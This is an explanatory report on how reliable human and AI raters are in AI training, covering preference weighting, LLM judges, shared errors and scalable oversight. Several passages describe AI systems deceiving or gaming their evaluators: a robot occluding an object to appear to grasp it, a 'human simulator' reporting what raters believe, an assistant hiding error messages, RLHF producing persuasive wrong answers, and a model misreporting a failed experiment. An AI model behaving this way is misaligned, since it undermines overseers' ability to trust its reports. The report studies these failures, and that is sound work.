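The most demanding assumption is that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the model. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), a closely related condition holds essentially only if errors come from pure mistakes or inattention rather than biases tied to what the rater is reading. Independence also fails if some items are harder than others, because raters then tend to miss the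 same ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that gives each item its own difficulty. The probability of a correct verdict is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2.

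### Weighting preference data by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, so each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix. The matrix's diagonal holds the estimated probability of a correct verdict for each true label, and the average of these probabilities is the rater's reliability score. The algorithm also estimates the most probable preference for each pair of answers and discards the pairs it classes as ties.

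The method also reduces the influence of disputed pairs. It weights the votes by reliability and calculates their entropy $H$, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the weighted vote is evenly split. The pair's weight in training is then

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. A pair that splits equally reliable raters three to two gets 0.51, so it still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

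Huang and colleagues tested reliability weighting on two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). They added it to DPO, SimPO and IPO, three methods that train a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The baselines were the same methods with every rater weighted equally. The table shows the percentage of the time each trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Each cell lists the baseline first, then the reliability-weighted version. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length, and Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests.

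| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| DPO, MultiPref | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| SimPO, MultiPref | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| IPO, MultiPref | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
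| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| IPO, HelpSteer2 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Reliability weighting raised the length-adjusted score in all twelve comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in ten. Most gains were small. Several of the largest came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where the baseline had made both models much worse. Weighting reversed only part of Qwen's decline there.

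Some of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO after removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about. This produced about half of the method's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of its gain on AlpacaEval 2, so estimating reliability seems to help beyond simple filtering.

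The reliability scores are harder to interpret. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone whose verdict appeared in the same position in the data as one rater. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. Nobody compared the scores with known answers, and both benchmarks use AI judges, so the results show that these judges rated models trained on the weighted data higher, but not that the estimated preferences were correct. On a question of taste, a rater with a consistent minority view would also get a low score.

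### Matching the correction to the cause

The statistical methods need several raters, but the owner of the coding agent works alone. Other corrections change how developers collect verdicts, and some of them work with one rater. Each suits a different cause of inconsistency:

| Correction | Cause it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded items with known answers | Inattention and lack of skill | Mistakes unlike the seeded ones |
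| Repeated items | Having no opinion, or forming one on the spot | Errors the rater makes every time |
| Clearer criteria | Different readings of the question | Ignorance of the answer |
| More time and better tools | Hurried reading and missing information | Different values |
| Expert adjudication | Differences in expertise | Errors that cause no dispute |
| Keeping the spread of verdicts | Differences in values | Whether a factual claim is true |

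Seeded items, whose correct ratings are already known, measure accuracy directly, and even a short test can separate raters whose accuracy differs widely. Suppose a developer gives each rater 20 seeded items and keeps those who get at least 16 right. About 96% of raters who are right 90% of the time would pass, as would 5% of those who are right 60% of the time. To measure the catch rate, the share of bad items that raters catch, the developer must include enough bad items among the seeds and disguise the seeds so that raters don't take special care with them.

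Developers can combine seeded items with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset, initialized the algorithm with each annotator's errors on that subset, and then estimated the remaining labels. The trusted labels came from five independent annotations per item, so a mistake shared by all five could still be treated as correct.

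Repeated items need enough time between them for the rater to forget the first verdict. A developer who finds that a rater often reverses a choice can treat that choice as a weak preference or drop it. Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for repeating items, since people can give reasons for choices they never made.

Clearer criteria help if raters know the facts but are answering different questions, as the psychiatrists were when they scored disclaimers. But the item itself may still be ambiguous. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had two people check a model's answers to trivia questions against reference answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on one set of questions but 0.75 on a set of ambiguous ones.

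Time and tools help a rater who could find the answer but hasn't. For example, the coding agent's owner might open the script that a command runs. An expert is more useful when the script is hard to understand.

To save money, developers often send experts only the items on which other raters disagree. With the three independent raters above, a perfect expert who settled every disagreement would have to review 66% of the commands and would raise accuracy from 79.2% to 98.4%. The other 1.6% would stay wrong because all three raters gave the same wrong answer, so those commands would not be sent to the expert.

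When raters disagree because their values differ, the developer can keep the split in the training data instead of recording only the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, a reward model can learn to score it 0.41 higher than the other, which predicts the same 60-40 split. Treating the majority's choice as unanimous would push the scores much further apart.

### Replacing a rater with a model

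AI judges are cheaper than people and don't get tired, so many developers use them instead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a way to decide when this is justified. It requires at least three human raters and usually between 50 and 100 items. The developer sets aside one rater and measures how well that rater and the AI judge each match the remaining people. After repeating this for every rater, the developer accepts the judge if it does well enough against at least half of them.

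"Well enough" takes cost into account. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the excluded rater does, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the excluded rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if $\rho_f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues recommend an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, since replacing experts saves more money. A judge can therefore pass even if it matches the group somewhat less well than the expert it replaces.

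On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. Success varied even within a dataset. When judging pictures of skin lesions, the models passed when the questions were about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test removes the requirement that the same people judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In tests of 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness, so a developer can't assume a judge that works for one task will work for another.

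Both tests use agreement with people as the standard. This worked well on a set of pictures with known labels, where the average rater was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The standard is less useful if the people are often wrong. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for categorical verdicts, the ideal judge under their test predicts the majority vote. If the majority is wrong on 10% of items, a judge that is always right will match it on only 90% and score lower than a judge that always agrees with the majority, including its mistakes.

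A test can also be too easy to pass when people hardly agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Pooling raters can also hide a model's failure within particular groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

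Many researchers don't check their automated judges against people. Ilia and Aziz examined 67 papers about measuring how uncertain language models are, and only 14 of the 61 that used automated judges made this comparison. In Ilia and Aziz's own experiments, which used judges to rank seven measures of a model's confidence, a judge's agreement with people only roughly predicted whether it would lead researchers to the right conclusion. In one setting, judges that agreed poorly with people ranked the best measure about as high as good judges did, but in several others the poor judges ranked it fifth or sixth.

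### Errors that all raters share

Suppose five people review 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good, 60 are obviously bad, and 40 are bad but persuasive. Everyone approves the good answers and rejects the obviously bad ones, but four of the five approve the persuasive ones. Those four agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1. The Dawid-Skene algorithm will estimate that only 60 answers are bad and that the four catch all of them, although they actually catch 60 of the 100 bad answers. The fifth rater, who made no mistakes, appears to have rejected 40 good answers and gets the lowest reliability score.

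More raters who share the error would only strengthen this conclusion, and better statistics can't correct it from the verdicts alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for numerical scores from AI judges, and the argument applies equally to people. Write rater $j$'s score for an answer as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any number $h$,

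$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

If an answer is better by $h$ than the developer thinks, and every rater is too harsh by $h$, the scores will be the same as if the developer were right. The differences between raters' scores will also be the same, because $h$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

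Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much shared error two judges' individual error rates allow. If the judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims they both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both judges. If the more accurate judge makes only mistakes that the other also makes, 5% pass both, ten times as many.

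AI judges do make large shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six difficult science questions on which four models had apparently given the same wrong answer. Two of the answers were right but had been marked wrong because of their format. The other four came from a convention or assumption that the models shared. Human experts can also share errors, as the twelve teaching experts did when they accepted the mistake about DNA replication.

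When reviewers share a bias, repeated checks can raise confidence in a wrong label. Suppose a developer thinks reviewers confirm 90% of correct labels and 30% of incorrect ones. If reviewers err independently, each confirmation triples the odds that a label is correct, and five multiply them by 243. But if every reviewer prefers the longer answer, and the label favors it, all five may confirm the label whether or not it is right. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that tracks this possibility and can request a fresh label or an arbitrator instead of another confirmation. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Using the procedure still requires knowing how the bias affects reviewers, which can't be determined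 from the verdicts alone.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

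To find errors that the raters share, developers need to test items on which the raters agree, using a check more reliable than the raters' verdicts. They could draw a random sample of unanimous approvals and test the outputs, for example by running code or measuring what happened afterward. If all 300 approvals in a sample pass a reliable check, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the share of unanimous approvals that are wrong.

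## When raters cannot tell whether the system is right

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it fooled the raters by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, presented the method, which needed human feedback on less than 1% of what an agent did. A reward model scored the rest, so a few mistaken judgments could affect the scores of thousands of clips that nobody had watched.

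Even careful raters could have made this mistake, because the video lacked the depth information they needed. A rater who watched the clip again would probably have made the same choice, and so would a colleague. Agreement statistics would therefore have made the raters look reliable, and collecting more judgments of the original video would only have reinforced the error. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

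### Convincing answers and correct ones

Wording can mislead readers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2024) had language models write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark the errors. Raters noticed fewer factual errors when the wording was more assertive. Preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The models are now old, but that matters less for the finding about assertiveness, which is mainly about readers.

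Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 20% of questions wrongly, and raters never reject a right answer. One chatbot hedges, and raters catch 60% of its errors. The other sounds certain, and raters catch 40%. Raters then approve 88% of the hedging chatbot's answers and 92% of the confident one's, so the confident chatbot looks better although the two are equally accurate. To correct for this, a developer would need to measure the share of errors raters catch separately for each style, using wrong answers that sound as confident as that chatbot's answers.

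### Reporting what is true or what the rater will believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a more general argument about what raters can't distinguish. They imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond, while the vault's owners watch the room through a camera. The system contains a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the video may look normal. But to predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the theft or the tampering somehow.

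The owners want to train the system to report what it has inferred, for example by answering "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on answers that people give after watching the video. Two very different reporting systems could do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the model's internal representation of the situation into words. A *human simulator* reports what it predicts a person would conclude from the video.

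Suppose a rater approves a report when it matches what they believe:

| What happened | What the rater believes | Translator's report | Simulator's report | Which report the rater approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place, in full view | Safe | Safe | Safe | Both |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Both |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | Safe | Stolen | Safe | Simulator's only |
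| It stays in place, but a camera fault hides it | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Simulator's only |

The simulator and the translator get the same verdicts whenever the rater is right, so even a million such cases would not help the owners tell them apart. When the rater is wrong, the rater approves the simulator's answer and rejects the translator's. If that happens in 20 of 1,000 cases, the simulator gets 1,000 approvals and the translator gets 980.

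A perfect record can therefore count against a system. If the rater is mistaken in 2% of cases, independently, a system that always reported the truth would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of receiving a thousand approvals in a row ($0.98^{1000}$). Such a record would imply either that the rater is mistaken much less than 2% of the time or that the system is telling the rater what they already believe.

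Developers could train only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Raters would then no longer make the mistakes that favor the simulator, but they would approve the simulator's answers as often as the translator's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible at first sight that a model which already understands the situation would learn to describe it directly. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and they could describe a case in which this one fails. Someone who thinks that case is unlikely can still expect honest reports, but because of their view of how training works rather than because of the approvals.

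The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, though most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

The table assumes that the rater's belief stays the same whatever the system reports. That holds when people label videos in advance. But a rater who hears "the diamond is a copy" might go and examine the diamond, and would then approve the translator. How much this helps depends on whether the rater can check.

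### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of raters with incomplete information. In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics software on a user's computer. It first installs a driver and may then attempt a second installation, which can fail. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can set its command to discard error messages, and if the second installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

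Give stopping after the driver a value of 0. A failure that the user can see is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 − $r$, where $r$ is the extra harm of not knowing about it. Let $h$ be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log shows only the driver. The silent log then seems worth $-h(5+r)$, and hiding the failure looks better than showing it whenever

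$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 5, the threshold is 50%. The values then look like this to a trusting rater and a suspicious one:

| What the assistant did | True value | Apparent value at 20% suspicion | Apparent value at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the driver | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Tried, failed and showed the error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Tried, failed and hid the error | −10 | −2 | −6 |

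The trusting rater prefers the worst outcome to an honest failure. The suspicious rater avoids this mistake but marks down an assistant that sensibly stops when the second installation is unlikely to succeed. This rater favors an assistant that attempts the installation and shows the error.

Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, a system's behavior leads raters to overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, a system gives up real value to correct a rater's underestimate. Neither definition requires intent.

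They also prove that these are the only two ways for approval to select worse behavior in their model. Let $J$ be the average true value of a way of behaving and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the eyes of the raters. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose the behavior that raters like best is worse than the best behavior available. Its $J$ is lower and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is at least as high, so the left side of the equation is larger for it than for the best behavior. The right side must be larger too, which means that raters overestimate it more than they do the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both.

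The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose by expected value, with random variation that follows the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same log. In practice, comparisons are limited and raters reason less well, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad.

How suspicious a rater should be depends on how the system behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would give feedback that was right on average, even without seeing the log. But an owner who knew that much would not need to infer the system's competence from approvals.

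### Correcting for what raters believed

Developers can interpret a rater's verdict differently if they know what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes solves the problem completely. In their second example, the assistant may install NumPy, a code library, with a command that reports only errors. If the log shows no error, either the installation worked or the assistant never tried it. If the learning algorithm is given the probability the rater assigned to each explanation, it can recover the true value of both outcomes from the verdicts.

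In the graphics example, a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant had switched off error reporting, so the rater's verdicts depend only on a weighted average of the value of ordinary success and the value of success with hidden errors. If the rater sees a success and thinks there is a 10% chance that error reporting was off, raising the value of success with hidden errors by 9 points and lowering the value of ordinary success by 1 leaves that average unchanged (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). The rater would make all the same comparisons, but an algorithm that settled on these values would favor hiding errors.

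Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a more general version. Asking what probability a rater assigns to every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". If feature $\omega$ matters to the rater by an amount $R_\omega$, then

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_\omega b_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_\omega a_\omega R_\omega$$

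where $b_\omega$ is how far the rater believes the feature is present and $a_\omega$ is how far it is actually present. When a rater gives 10 points to the robot that held its hand in front of the ball, believing that it had grasped it, the algorithm credits the 10 points to grasping. The robot did not grasp anything, so its own behavior earns 0.

To do this, the developers must know which features matter to the rater, what the rater believes after each observation, and which features are actually present. The last requirement largely assumes that the developers can already judge competence. Lang and Forré use the example of a mathematical proof that the rater can't follow. If developers could compute whether the proof was correct, they wouldn't need a rater to decide that, though they could still learn from the rater how much correctness matters compared with, say, brevity. A belief model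 of this kind can therefore help developers learn what people want, but they need other evidence to tell whether the system delivered it.

The rater's beliefs also have to vary enough. Suppose a programmer always assumes that code is correct if it passes its tests. The programmer's feedback then reveals the combined value of correct code and passing tests, but not the value of either alone, so it can't show how bad it would be for incorrect code to pass. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can exactly specify a person's beliefs or even their list of features. They propose using large AI models to build looser descriptions that still include the true one, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

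Raters can also misjudge a system's ability, even if they see everything it does. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one. A rater who watches a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff has to guess which kind of driver it will be after training.

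In a simplified version, the safe choice is worth 0, and the risky one leads to a second decision worth +10 if the agent gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If the agent is right with probability $w$, the risky choice is worth $20w - 10$ on average. A rater who thinks $w$ is 90% values the risky choice at +8 and approves it. If $w$ is really 30%, the risky choice is worth −4.

Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a study with people that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. A developer's description of a system to its raters may therefore influence their verdicts. The researchers also proved a limit on the damage. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most

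$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the step before. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, an error of 1 point could cost up to 20. The proof covers noiseless comparisons of single steps, with a disagreement about one action in one situation.

The best estimate of how well an agent will act depends on what it will be able to do after training. In simulations, raters who assumed that the agent would act perfectly often produced worse agents. Dandekar and colleagues note that forming the best estimate may require an oracle's knowledge. Raters thus need some idea of the agent's competence before they can give the feedback that developers hope to learn from.

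### What better-placed raters notice

A more direct remedy is to find raters who can see the mistakes. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system passes if its change to the code passes a set of tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. They either accepted each change or asked for further work, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

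Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had faults that the tests missed, such as breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those problems.

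The maintainers are fallible too. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%, though they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, compared with about 35 points before it.

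Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction when maintainers reject 32% of good changes and accept no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the adjusted score of 50% would fall to 41%. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the same system's adjusted score between about 43% and 63%.

The comparison has other limits. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and the AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest system it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, the maintainers noticed things that the tests were not written to check, so a passing test is incomplete as ground truth.

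The research group Epoch AI used its own staff's standards in the same way, testing six AI models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

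An earlier round shows how to read such scores. It had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score was the share of rubric items its work satisfied, and only 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A supervisor would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so a yes-or-no grade would have given every model zero and hidden the differences between them.

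Expert reviewers can catch errors that other raters might miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Somebody who read only the conclusion could easily have accepted it, but a researcher who knew how such experiments go wrong would check the settings.

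Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes it more likely that models will fail every task that remains, so these results don't show that AI models fail at everything Epoch does. The results also depend on the standard, since two Claude models in the November round matched a contractor's level at analysing a data center. With so few tasks, choosing different ones might also have changed the 17-point gap.

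### Helping raters judge harder work

Experts are expensive, and some work may be too difficult for any of them. Many researchers hope that AI assistance can let people judge such work anyway. A model might criticize an answer, two models might debate it, or a developer might break the task into parts that a person can check. These researchers hope that people can recognize a flaw when shown it, even if they would never have found it themselves.

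Early results with AI-written criticism were promising. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reported that people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they read AI-written criticisms of it. The paper also reported signs that the models had relevant knowledge that their criticisms left out, which is the problem in the vault example. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) reported that raters preferred AI criticism of faulty code to human criticism in 63% of cases. The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

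Debate gives the rater an argument from each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. If they were equally accurate whichever answer was right, they were 7.3 times as likely to choose an answer when it was right as when it was wrong after a debate (0.88/0.12), and 1.5 times as likely without one (0.60/0.40).

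This is a large improvement, but the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had reliable evidence to reason from. In the robot case, the debaters might argue over whether the hand was around the object or in front of it, but a rater who had only the original video could not tell which was right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but results were mixed on other tasks.

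Breaking up the work helps when each part is easy to judge. Suppose a task has 20 steps, 5% of steps are bad, a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones, and somebody repairs every step the reviewer rejects. About 64% of tasks start with at least one bad step, and about 9.5% still have one after the repairs. This calculation leaves out errors in how the steps fit together. Two parts of a program may each work as described but use different units, and a reviewer who sees one part at a time would approve both.

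Assistance also adds a source of error, because the assistant can be wrong. Dong and colleagues' teaching experts missed more than half of the planted errors in an AI judge's scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' AI judge was less accurate about errors it could not fix on its own, so AI assistants may be least reliable where people most need them. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a critic similar to the system under review may also favor that system's output.

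Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. But an attentive programmer could have recognized most of those commands as dangerous. The result shows that software can make up for inattention, which is an easier problem than judging work that nobody involved fully understands.

Whether assistance would help the coding agent's owner depends on what the owner can check. If a critic warns that a script will delete a folder, the owner can find the line in the script. But if the harm depends on whether another program will need that folder next week, reading the script isn't enough. The owner would have to run it on a copy of the whole system and see what breaks.

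## Training a system on the approval it is judged by

Training a system on raters' approval reinforces correct answers, but also wrong answers whose errors the raters miss. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

### How approval can rise while correctness stays level

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 600 right. The other 400 are beyond it, so it always gets them wrong. A quarter of its wrong answers are persuasive and the rest are obviously wrong. Raters approve 95% of right answers, 70% of persuasive wrong ones and 20% of obviously wrong ones. In each round of training, the developer adjusts how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer to a question, in proportion to how often raters approve that kind.

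Nothing changes on the 600 easy questions, because the chatbot has only right answers to choose from. On the hard ones, raters approve persuasive answers 3.5 times as often as obviously wrong ones (0.70/0.20). The ratio of persuasive to obviously wrong answers therefore rises from 1:3 to 3.5:3 after one round and 12.25:3 after two.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
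| Correct answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasive share of wrong answers | 25% | 54% | 80% |
| False-approval rate | 32.5% | 47% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| Success rate estimated with the old false-approval rate | 60% | 69% | 78% |

The last row applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the false-approval rate measured before training. A developer using this correction would conclude that training had raised the success rate from 60% to 78%, when it hadn't changed. The raters are as careful as before, but their false-approval rate has risen because it is an average over different kinds of mistake, and training has made the kind they tend to miss more common. An individual approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, since 81% of approved answers were right before training and only 70% are right after two rounds.

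Training on approval improves a system that can sometimes find the right answer. Suppose that on each hard question the chatbot starts with a 20% chance of a right answer, a 20% chance of a persuasive wrong one and a 60% chance of an obviously wrong one. After two rounds of training, the chance of a right answer rises to 60% and the chance of a persuasive wrong one to 32%. The false-approval rate again rises from 32.5% to 60%. So a system can become much more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

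With a reward model's scores, developers can express the same split as a formula. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow a normal distribution. When a developer selects answers with high scores, the share of the gain in score that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers to the same question and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If both are 1 point, the best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, and half of that gain will be real. If $\sigma_q$ is only 0.2, the winner will still score about 1.8 points above average, but only 0.07 of a point will be real. When none of the answers is much better than the others, selection mostly finds errors in the scores.

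Some of those errors are only in the reward model, and people would reject the outputs that exploit them. One early summarisation system, for example, learned to write barely readable summaries that scored highly on an automatic formula. Other errors are mistakes by the raters that the reward model learned from their verdicts. Outputs that exploit these can fool people too, so a developer who reads a few examples may not notice anything wrong.

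### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They used two tasks for which they had ground truth. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, a model writes a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

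Wen and colleagues trained small language models with three rewards. For QuALITY, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

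Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

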